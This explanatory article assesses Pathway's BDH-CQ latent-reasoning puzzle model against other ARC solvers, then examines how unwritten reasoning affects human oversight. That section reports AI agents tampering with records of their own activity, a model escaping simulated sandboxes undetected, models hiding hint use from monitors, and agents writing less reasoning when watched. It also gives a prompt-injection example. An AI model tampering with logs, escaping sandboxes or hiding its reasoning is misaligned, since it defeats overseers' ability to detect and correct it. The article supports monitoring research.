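Abstract-CoT, from 2026, is a compromise between written and latent reasoning. The model still produces its reasoning one token at a time, but it uses a small reserved vocabulary of non-word tokens that it learns for the purpose. Engdahl and colleagues report that it performs nearly as well as written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. But each step must pass through a single token, so Abstract-CoT lacks the wide internal state that BDH-CQ carries from one step to the next.

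Others have tried to adapt the small puzzle solvers to language. HRM-Text (2026) applies HRM's two-speed loops to a language model with one billion parameters. Engdahl and colleagues credit it with strong results in knowledge, reading and mathematics, but give no scores. ARC Prize's findings raise the question of how well an ordinary Transformer would do with the same training. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) runs TRM's loop inside each prediction of the next token, so that the model refines its internal state without adding text.

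Research on the puzzle solvers has continued since BDH-CQ appeared. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (August 2026) is about guiding models such as TRM while they run, without waiting for the final answer.

### The models side by side

Only the ARC-AGI-1 scores in this table can be compared with one another. Even that comparison is rough, because HRM, TRM and CompressARC trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations. HRM's cost is from its run on the semi-private test set.

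| Model | Parameters | Where the reasoning happens | Trains on the test puzzle? | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | repeated updates to a workspace | no, reads its demonstrations | 29.5%, ARC-AGI-1 public | $0.0007 per puzzle |
| TRM | 7 million | one network revising notes and answer | yes | 44.6%, ARC-AGI-1 public | $1.76 per puzzle |
| HRM | 27 million | two networks at different speeds, plus an outer loop | yes | 40.3%, ARC-AGI-1 public; 32% semi-private | $1.48 per puzzle |
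| CompressARC | 76,000 | the training itself | yes, and on nothing else | 20%, ARC-AGI-1 public | about 20 minutes on a consumer card |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | vectors fed back as inputs | no | 34.1%, GSM8k | a third of the tokens of written reasoning |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | a block of layers repeated for each token | no | rises with more loops | up to the work of a 50-billion-parameter model |
| Ouro, with the new reward | 2.6 billion | four loops per token, plus written text | no | 26.7%, AIME 2026 | about four times the work per token of one pass |
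| Abstract-CoT | not stated | short sequences of learned codes | no | close to written reasoning | up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens |
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | HRM's loops, applied to text | no | not stated | not stated |

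## Does the result show that architecture matters as much as scale?

BDH-CQ differs from the language models on the leaderboard in size, training data, range of tasks and architecture, so its low cost alone can't show which difference is responsible. In Pathway's press release, Łukasz Kaiser credits the architecture, saying that "model architecture, not just scale, can drive the next leap in AI reasoning".

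People could read that sentence as any of three claims. The August result is good evidence that a small specialist can do one task cheaply, weak evidence that BDH is better than a Transformer of the same size and training, and almost no evidence about whether BDH will keep an advantage in large general models.

To claim that architecture matters as much as scale, you also need to measure both in the same unit. One option is the number of parameters a Transformer would need, after the same training, to match BDH-CQ's 29.5%. Nobody has published that number. If it were 600 million, the architecture would be equivalent to a fourfold increase in scale on this test, while 150 million would mean it gave no advantage.

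### Small Transformers are cheap too

BDH-CQ shows that a specialist model can be cheap, but several small Transformers show this too. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, by the developer mvakde, describes an ordinary four-layer Transformer with 28 million parameters that scored 27.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The whole run cost $2, including two hours of training on a single A100 chip. A later version with eight layers scored 44% and cost 67 cents, with an hour and a half of training on a consumer graphics card.

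Another system, VARC, treats the puzzles as pictures. According to *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), it places each grid on a larger canvas and uses a standard vision Transformer to turn the input image into the output image. A version with 18 million parameters scored 54.5%, and the best result was 60.4%. N8Programs reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a 50-million-parameter Transformer in the same format as the open Qwen3 language models scored 47.75%.

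| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost of the full set | Trains on the test puzzles' demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | $0.28, without training | no |
| mvakde, first version | 28 million | 27.5% | $2, with training | yes |
| mvakde, later version | not stated | 44% | $0.67, with training | yes |
| N8Programs | 50 million | 47.75% | not stated | yes |
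| VARC | 18 million | 54.5% | not stated | yes |

These scores aren't conclusive evidence against BDH because, as the last column shows, all four Transformers adjusted their parameters to the demonstrations of the puzzles they were tested on (with the test answers hidden), and BDH-CQ did not. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reports that this extra training gave up to six times the accuracy of fine-tuned models without it, and that a language model with 8 billion parameters reached 53% on the public puzzles with it.

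The models' usual parameter counts may also not be directly comparable. TRM, the small recursive solver, is usually listed at 7 million parameters. mvakde points out that this figure excludes its table of learned puzzle codes, which brings the total to more than 300 million by a conservative estimate, and that HRM's count has a similar omission. Pathway says BDH-CQ has no such table because it was trained without puzzle identifiers. BDH-CQ may therefore be smaller than TRM when all trained parameters are counted.

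### The closest available comparison

A fair comparison for BDH-CQ would be a Transformer that reads the demonstrations without changing its parameters. N8Programs' models come closest, because the page also lists scores apparently obtained without test-time training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Score with fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 3.4 billion | 4.4% |
| 50 million | 0.5 billion | 2.6% |
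| 50 million | 1.1 billion | 5.1% |
| 50 million | 3.0 billion | 9.0% |
| 50 million | 3.4 billion | 8.5% |
| 440 million | 0.8 billion | 9.25% |

N8Programs labels these scores "identity greedy", which presumably means that the model ran once on each unaltered puzzle and chose the most likely token at every step. The most comparable figure for BDH-CQ is the 24.25% it scored with its first answers. That is more than two and a half times the score of a Transformer nearly three times its size. This is the best hint so far that BDH might be the better design for this kind of puzzle.

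It is only a hint, though. The 440-million-parameter model had been trained on only 0.8 billion tokens, and its score may still have been rising. The page doesn't list the training puzzles, so the Transformers may have learned from a much poorer collection than BDH-CQ did. And BDH-CQ's first answer had already been through Pathway's ranking stage.

The table also shows how size and training time trade off within a single design. With 3.4 billion training tokens, a sevenfold increase in parameters roughly doubled the score. The largest model matched the 50-million-parameter model's best score with about a quarter of the tokens, but it needed about 2.3 times as much computation, estimated as parameters multiplied by tokens. On these puzzles, making a Transformer bigger is not obviously the best use of extra computing power, even if the architecture stays the same.

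### What else could explain the score

BDH-CQ needs fewer parameters because it is specialised. N8Programs' Transformers need a vocabulary of only 19 tokens, enough for ten colours and some markers. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses about 39 million of its 124 million parameters for its vocabulary table.

The training puzzles may matter even more. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde argues that language models' ARC scores have risen mainly because of later training, and probably depend on how many synthetic ARC-like puzzles that training includes. The evidence is that models without this later training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. This is an outsider's inference about companies that don't publish their data. But if such puzzles matter this much for general language models, they should matter more for BDH-CQ, whose disclosed training data consists entirely of ARC-style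 puzzles.

Selecting among several candidate answers can also raise a score without changing the network's design. N8Programs raised the same trained model's score from 9.0% to 47.75% by adding test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered copies of each puzzle. Pooling the candidates of three separately adapted models raised it to 51.5%. A separate network trained to judge the candidates didn't improve on voting. mvakde found that several runs of the 44% system together solved 55% of the puzzles, so perfect selection among their answers would have added 11 points.

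BDH may still contribute to the result, but specialisation, training puzzles and selection could each account for a large part of it, and the paper gives no way to tell how large.

### The experiments that are missing

Engdahl and colleagues compare BDH-CQ with systems on the leaderboard, but not with any other network trained on the same puzzles. They also report no ablations, which are tests that remove or replace one part of a system, retrain it, and measure the change. These four would answer most of the open questions:

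| Change, followed by retraining | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Replace the BDH layers with Transformer layers, but keep the memory and workspace | the contribution of BDH itself |
| Let the model look back at every demonstration, without a fixed-size memory | what the recurrent memory gains or loses |
| Process the query once, with extra layers to keep the arithmetic equal | whether repeated steps are better than the same amount of other computation |
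| Submit the answer from a single run on each unaltered puzzle (no retraining needed) | the contribution of candidate selection |

The first row matters most for the claim about architecture. A Transformer with a fixed-size memory and repeated latent steps might also score 29.5%. In that case, Pathway would have found a good way to organise a puzzle solver, but BDH's neurons and synapses would not explain the score. ARC Prize's analysis of HRM shows why this needs testing, because an ordinary Transformer came within about five points of HRM's two-speed design.

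The comparison should also include other recurrent networks, such as GLA, DeltaNet and Mamba-2 from SlayerLab's language experiment, which like BDH use a fixed amount of memory instead of a growing cache. If one of them did as well as BDH, the advantage would come from recurrent memory in general.

The comparison would need two versions of each competing model, one with as many parameters as the BDH and one that uses as much computation. A BDH reuses its weights across layers, so it does more computation than a Transformer of the same size, and a Transformer matched on computation would have more parameters. If the BDH clearly outperformed both versions, its advantage would be hard to attribute to size or computation.

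A careless baseline would also make BDH look better than it is. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2025) found that a standard vision Transformer fails on most ARC puzzles even after a million examples of each one. A large part of the problem is how the network represents the grid. mvakde's Transformer labels each cell with its row, its column and whether it belongs to the input or the output, so that matching cells get matching positions. When mvakde replaced these labels with ordinary one-dimensional numbering, the score dropped from 44% to 24%. That 20-point difference is far larger than most architectural changes produce, and it came from changing only the position labels.

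Nor would the basic experiment cost much. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 150 million parameters and 3 billion tokens come to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H200 running at a tenth of its peak speed would need about seven and a half hours, which costs a little over $20 at Pathway's assumed rate of $3 an hour. BDH-CQ may have trained on far more than 3 billion tokens, but even a hundred times as many would bring the bill to only $2,250. (Tuning the baseline properly would multiply this several times over.)

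One run of each model wouldn't be enough. If two equally good models disagree on 80 of the 400 puzzles, their scores will typically differ by about nine puzzles by chance, or a little over two percentage points. The researchers would want a gap of five points or more, or several training runs of each design.

Pathway's three effort levels are the closest thing in the paper to an ablation, but Engdahl and colleagues trained the model with latent steps and then reduced the number of steps. A network trained without them might have learned to do more of the computation in its ordinary layers, and could have scored well above or below the 21% that BDH-CQ reached at low effort.

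### The unsigned critique

The best-known list of these gaps is a comment posted in August on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Engdahl and colleagues. The commenter asks for tests of a Transformer and two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV, each with 150 million parameters, and of versions of BDH-CQ without recurrent memory, latent reasoning or in-context learning. The comment is anonymous and carries no authority of its own, but anyone can check it against the paper.

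The comment is right about baselines, ablations and disclosure. Its doubt about whether the model adjusts its parameters while processing demonstrations is unfounded, because the paper says plainly that they stay fixed.

The comment misstates the paper's claims about scaling. It presents the paper as asserting that the model's "capability boundaries move predictably with scale", but Engdahl and colleagues write that larger models and longer training "will test whether" this happens. The comment also puts "scales favorably" in quotation marks, but the paper says that the architecture "scales naturally" and mentions BDH's "favorable sequence-model scaling". The comment omits the sentence that most deserves the objection, in which the researchers say that early experiments already confirm Transformer-like scaling up to 600 billion parameters.

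The commenter also objects that the paper reports no language experiments. That is true of the August paper, though the 2025 BDH paper contains several. Overall, the commenter recommends that a workshop accept the work and that a main conference reject it or require a major revision. That seems about right for a paper with careful behavioural tests and a largely secret model.

### From 1 billion to 600 billion parameters

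Pathway gives only one sentence of evidence about large general models, which matter most commercially. It reports that in early experiments from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, "Transformer-like scaling laws apply during pretraining" and the models keep BDH-CQ's latent reasoning abilities. The paper gives no curves, token counts, comparison models or tests of latent reasoning at any of those sizes. The published evidence that BDH keeps pace with GPT-2-style Transformers covers only roughly 10 million to 1 billion parameters, according to Codesota's evidence summary.

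A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's size and its loss. For Transformers, each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by a roughly constant percentage, down to some floor. If BDH follows a law of the same form, it improves predictably as it grows, which is useful to know before spending money on a big model. That wouldn't mean that BDH is better than a Transformer, or that any early advantage will last.

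In this invented example, BDH starts with a loss 5% below the Transformer's at 1 billion parameters. The Transformer's loss falls by about 21% with each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | BDH's loss relative to the Transformer's, if it also falls by 21% | The same, if it falls by 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 95% | 95% |
| 10 billion | 95% | 97% |
| 100 billion | 95% | 99.5% |
| 600 billion | 95% | 101% |

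In the middle column, the BDH model always matches a Transformer about two thirds larger. In the last column, that advantage disappears before the models reach 200 billion parameters. Both columns would count as Transformer-like scaling, and only published curves for both designs could show which is closer to the truth.

An ordinary budget also couldn't have covered full training runs for the largest experiments. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which means 12 trillion tokens for a model with 600 billion parameters. If every parameter is used for every token, training takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. H200 chips running at 40% of peak speed would need around 30 million chip-hours, or $90 million at $3 an hour, which is three times Pathway's total seed funding. The experiments at that size were probably short. Short runs can show that a design trains stably,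 but they are much weaker evidence of what the finished model could do.

News outlets reported the sentence differently. TechRadar wrote that Pathway had confirmed the scaling laws, while Live Science wrote that the company plans to reach 600 billion parameters.

Amazon's account adds little on this point. The article on how Pathway trains BDH, which Pathway listed in its press section on 8 September 2026 as the work of the AWS Machine Learning Blog, is about Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, a service for running training jobs across hundreds or thousands of chips. It explains that BDH grows in only one dimension, the number of neurons, and so is simpler to divide among machines than a Transformer. Engdahl and colleagues similarly expect BDH-CQ to be easy to train at a trillion parameters. These are engineering conveniences, and they could be valuable ones, but the article has no results for any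 model larger than BDH-CQ. (It gives BDH-CQ's own score as 29.2%, a third version of the number.)

The AWS Machine Learning Blog article also says that the computation needed to train Transformers grows exponentially with model size, but for a fixed amount of training text, it grows roughly in proportion to size. That makes scaling expensive, but the growth is not nearly fast enough to force everyone to change architecture.

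### Why coloured grids say little about general models

General models are large mostly because they store facts, and the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 require almost none. Having little room for facts therefore doesn't hurt a model's score. A language model needs that room, because better reasoning can't supply a date or a chemical formula that the model never stored.

Latent reasoning may not keep its advantage in other subjects either. In the Coconut experiments, continuous thoughts roughly doubled the score on school mathematics compared with answering directly, but written steps scored higher still. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't predict scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, very well. mvakde's Transformer scored 44% on the first and 7% on the second, and mvakde notes that every language model scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, including those trained to reason at length.

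Pathway's plans would test the claim properly. The company intends to try ARC-AGI-2, the newer ARC-AGI-3 and mathematical reasoning, and to build a large language model that reasons in latent space. Its introduction to BDH-CQ gives the example of planning a trip across several countries, where flights, visas and budgets constrain one another and the system has to repair the plan after a cancelled flight without starting again. Planning such a trip would test persistent memory much better than a puzzle with three demonstrations does.

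None of these results had appeared by early December 2026. In mid-November, Pathway's home page still led with ARC-AGI-1 and Sudoku Extreme, and showed no ARC-AGI-2 score and no language model. The evidence for an advantage in general models is therefore no stronger than it was in August. But less than four months is a short time to build and test a large model, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure.

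### Better algorithms without a new architecture

Research on AI progress supports the idea that performance depends on more than computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means developers can reach a given level of performance with about a sixth of the computation they needed a year earlier.

An algorithmic improvement can be a new architecture, but it can also be cleaner data, a better training objective or a faster optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. mvakde's two models, both Transformers, are a small example. For the second, mvakde changed the optimiser, swapped in newer versions of standard components, made the training data more varied and doubled the number of layers. The score rose from 27.5% to 44%, and the cost fell to a third.

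Progress of this kind keeps raising the standard a new architecture has to beat. At a sixfold annual rate, a design that needed a third as much training computation as a Transformer would be about seven months ahead. It would keep that lead only if later improvements worked equally well on it, and for years researchers have developed most improvements on Transformers.

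## What unwritten reasoning means for human oversight

BDH-CQ itself poses very little risk. It takes in and returns coloured grids, has no tools or accounts to misuse, and anyone with the answer key can check its work in seconds. Unwritten reasoning becomes a safety question if the method moves into general language models, as Pathway intends. Those models increasingly act on people's behalf, often where there is no answer key, and people supervise them partly by reading their reasoning.

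### What people learn from a chain of thought

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. When a model writes a chain of thought, that evidence includes its plans. A monitor, typically a second AI model, can read the plan and stop an action before it happens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

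The way a Transformer calculates gives us reason to expect its written reasoning to be informative. It can do only so many calculations in a row before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs a longer chain than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, as a person does in long multiplication, so the text is part of the calculation. On an easier problem, the model can settle on its answer internally, and the text doesn't have to reflect how it did so.

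Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can leave out an important influence on that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between what influenced an answer and the process that produced it. A model could write out every step of a proof accurately and never mention that it was working towards an answer the user had suggested. Models have done similar things in experiments, and Korbak and colleagues recommend reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods because some misbehaviour will go undetected.

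### What a finished answer leaves out

BDH-CQ produces no text for overseers to read. Engdahl and colleagues acknowledge that its finished grids "do not identify the latent rule the model followed", so a narrow rule applied perfectly can look the same as the right rule applied badly.

For a grid, this is a nuisance to researchers. It would matter more for a travel planner, one of Pathway's examples of a future use. Suppose the planner returns an itinerary that avoids one country. The reason could be a visa requirement, the budget, or an instruction that somebody hid in a web page to steer customers elsewhere. All three could produce the same itinerary, and a traveller who checked every flight would find nothing wrong. A written chain of thought might reveal the hidden instruction, though it might also omit it.

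Experiments can replace some of this reading. For example, the ConceptARC rerun with meaningless labels tested for the labels' influence without any reasoning text. But the researchers had to suspect the labels first, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem nobody had thought to test for. A rerun is also of little use after an agent has sent a payment.

### Ordinary language models need less text too

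Latent reasoning would replace written reasoning, which is already becoming less useful for oversight. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues used two proxies for monitorability, measuring how well a model reasons without written steps and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. A high score on either makes a model harder to monitor, because it can reason without the text or leave things out of it.

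They found that lower perplexity in pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining, so a developer can end up with a less monitorable model without choosing latent reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants all leading labs to publish both numbers.

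The results on control are less settled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that they got worse at it with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The November study found that reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, can make them better at it, as can training on model-generated data. The effect presumably depends on the details of the training. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable.

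AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

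A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had only reached problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

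Another AISI experiment is more relevant to latent reasoning because its monitor saw only the model's actions. A monitor would have little else to check if an agent reasoned the way BDH-CQ does. The researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off test environments. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that took the most complicated series of actions.

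The same news report describes a case in which the text did help. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their written reasoning about it remained transparent. If the agents had reasoned without writing, investigators would have had only the records the agents had tried to alter.

### Inkling 2 Mini and the effect of more loops

Inkling 2 Mini is a more direct test of how unwritten computation affects monitoring. The AI company Thinking Machines released this language model, a looped Transformer with open weights, on 20 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that 12 of its 24 layers run three times per token. Each token therefore takes 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer passes, twice as many as without the loops.

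The model has 26.4 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of them for any one token. It uses 3.4 billion per token, or 5.4 billion if repeated parameters are counted each time they are used, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

The looped model still writes plenty of text for a monitor to read. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it produced about 152,000 output tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B, an unlooped model with the same overall score.

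To measure the effect of looping, Thinking Machines built a research model with an adjustable number of loops. With one pass, the model could do tasks that would take a person about 16 seconds, without written reasoning. With three passes, this rose to 37 seconds. On a step-by-step reasoning benchmark, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in its training. Its chain of thought became shorter with more passes but stayed legible, and its results on sabotage tests showed no upward trend.

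These results are fairly reassuring, but legible text can still omit the real reason for an answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested for such omissions in the Ouro models, which normally make four passes per token. In five of the eight tasks, the model received a question along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it received a condition that the answer should take into account. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the first had used this hint.

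A model will sometimes be right without the hint, so its reasoning shouldn't mention the hint every time. The score allows for this:

```
A     = (P1 − P0) / P1      smallest share of correct answers due to the hint
score = F / A               or 1, if F is larger than A
```

P1 is the share of answers that are correct with the hint, P0 is the share without it, and F is the share of correct answers with the hint in which the judge sees the hint being used. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 50% without. Then at least 30/80 = 37.5% of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the judge sees the hint being used in 30% of all correct answers with the hint, the score is 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8, or 80%.

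More loops lowered the score on three tasks when the researchers told the model to conceal its use of the hint. The smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Task | 4 passes per token | 8 passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Eight passes is also double Ouro's normal setting, although its accuracy held up on most tasks. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with unlooped ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is noisier because the models also differ in training.

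Experts and reporters disagree about whether looping explains GPT-6 Astra's silent reasoning. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra is looped and that this could make some or all of its reasoning invisible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest chain of calculations in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka, in an article translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that nobody calls GPT-5.6 Sol less interpretable than its sibling Luna, which needs 80% more tokens for similar performance.

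Raschka may be right about Astra, but fewer mistakes can't be the whole explanation for looped models in general. When Thinking Machines changed only the number of passes, the length of task the model could do without text more than doubled. Still, 37 seconds is far short of Astra's 40 minutes. The two tests may not be directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests general capability matters far more than a couple of extra loops.

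BDH-CQ leaves much more of its reasoning unwritten than Inkling or Ouro. Those two models loop briefly, write a token and loop again, so an investigator can at least compare the text with the answer. BDH-CQ does all its intermediate work in the latent workspace, so there is no written reasoning to compare.

### Reading BDH's memory instead

Pathway argues that people may not need written reasoning if they can read the model's internal state. Kosowski and colleagues designed BDH partly to make that possible. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at once, so an investigator has far fewer to examine, and because their activity can't be negative, one neuron's activity can't cancel another's.

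They also looked at the synapses that make up BDH's short-term memory. In models trained on European Parliament transcripts, they found individual synapses that grew stronger when the text turned to a particular topic, such as currencies. The currency synapse was clearly stronger on sentences about currencies than on sentences about European politics that mentioned no currencies.

This is evidence that a single entry in the memory can have a meaning people recognise. The second comparison matters because anyone who searches enough entries will find some that match a topic by chance. But each layer has more than a billion possible synapses, and a handful of readable ones doesn't show how many of the rest are readable. An overseer also needs to know what the model will do about currencies, which is much harder to determine than whether a text is about them.

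Nobody has published a similar analysis of BDH-CQ. Engdahl and colleagues don't report what share of the model's neurons are active, whether any of its memory entries track a concept such as "inside" or "overlap", or what changes in the workspace from one step to the next. The 2025 tests examined a memory that builds up as a model reads text. BDH-CQ's workspace is a different component, which the model rewrites repeatedly while working on one query, so the earlier results may not apply to it.

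Researchers have had some success reading latent steps in another model. Hao and colleagues made Coconut, a language model that reasons in continuous thoughts, switch back to words partway through a problem, and the probabilities of its next words showed which branches it was evaluating. This worked because Coconut had learned to continue in words from that point, whereas BDH-CQ has learned to produce only grids. An investigator could try running BDH-CQ's decoder on an unfinished workspace, which might show a half-solved puzzle, but as far as the published equations show, the decoder was trained only on finished answers.

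### Turning latent steps into language when needed

Engdahl and colleagues suggest a compromise in which future models could do most of their reasoning without writing it out, to stay efficient, and put steps into words when they have to communicate, use a tool or let someone check their work. They have not built such a system, and how much it would help depends on a design choice they leave open.

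In one version, the model writes down a step and must use that text to continue. The text is part of the calculation, as in long multiplication, so a false step tends to spoil the answer. In the other version, the model translates its latent state into words for a reader but continues from the state itself. The translation could then be wrong without affecting the answer, so training the model to answer correctly would not train it to translate accurately. The second version keeps more of the savings from unwritten reasoning, because the model can skip the translation when nobody asks for it.

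Extra training might make such translations more accurate. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The stage uses no human labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to suit a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. These models already write chains of thought, so it is unknown whether the method would work on text translated from a latent workspace. Even a translation that predicts the answer well can omit what led to it.

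### What evidence would settle it

To establish that latent states can replace readable reasoning, researchers would need to show that people can learn things from them that the answer alone doesn't reveal. Grid puzzles are a good place to start, because researchers know the correct rule for every puzzle.

The two-rule puzzles, in which a marker in the corner determines which rule applies, would be a good test of whether BDH-CQ's latent state is useful for oversight. The model solved 68 of the 120, and its finished grids don't always show whether it failed by choosing the wrong rule or by applying the right one badly. An investigator could try to predict its choice of rule from the latent state before it decodes the grid. If those predictions were more accurate than predictions made from the finished grid, the latent state would provide useful information that the grid doesn't.

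A state can contain information that the model never uses, so prediction alone isn't enough. The investigator should also change only the part of the state that seems to represent the first rule, so that it represents the second. If the output then follows the second rule, the investigator has found something that controls the answer.

In a harder test, one team would plant a flaw in some models by training them to rely on a hidden shortcut, such as a meaningless mark in the input, and would train other models without it. A second team, not knowing which models were which, would look for the shortcut using only the latent states. A third would do the same using written chains of thought from models trained to write them. The comparison should use the same false-alarm rate for both methods, since a method that flags everything will catch every flaw. Telling an 80% detection rate from a 60%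 one would take about 80 flawed cases for each method.

Methods that can read latent states on grids would still have to work on language, where concepts are less tidy and a model may have information that people are examining it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had information that a monitor was present. Researchers would need to check whether latent states stay readable under those conditions and as models grow and are trained further.

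Pathway has the weights and the puzzles, so it could run the first two tests on BDH-CQ now. A fair comparison with written reasoning won't be possible until there is a BDH model that can solve the same problems both with and without writing out its steps.
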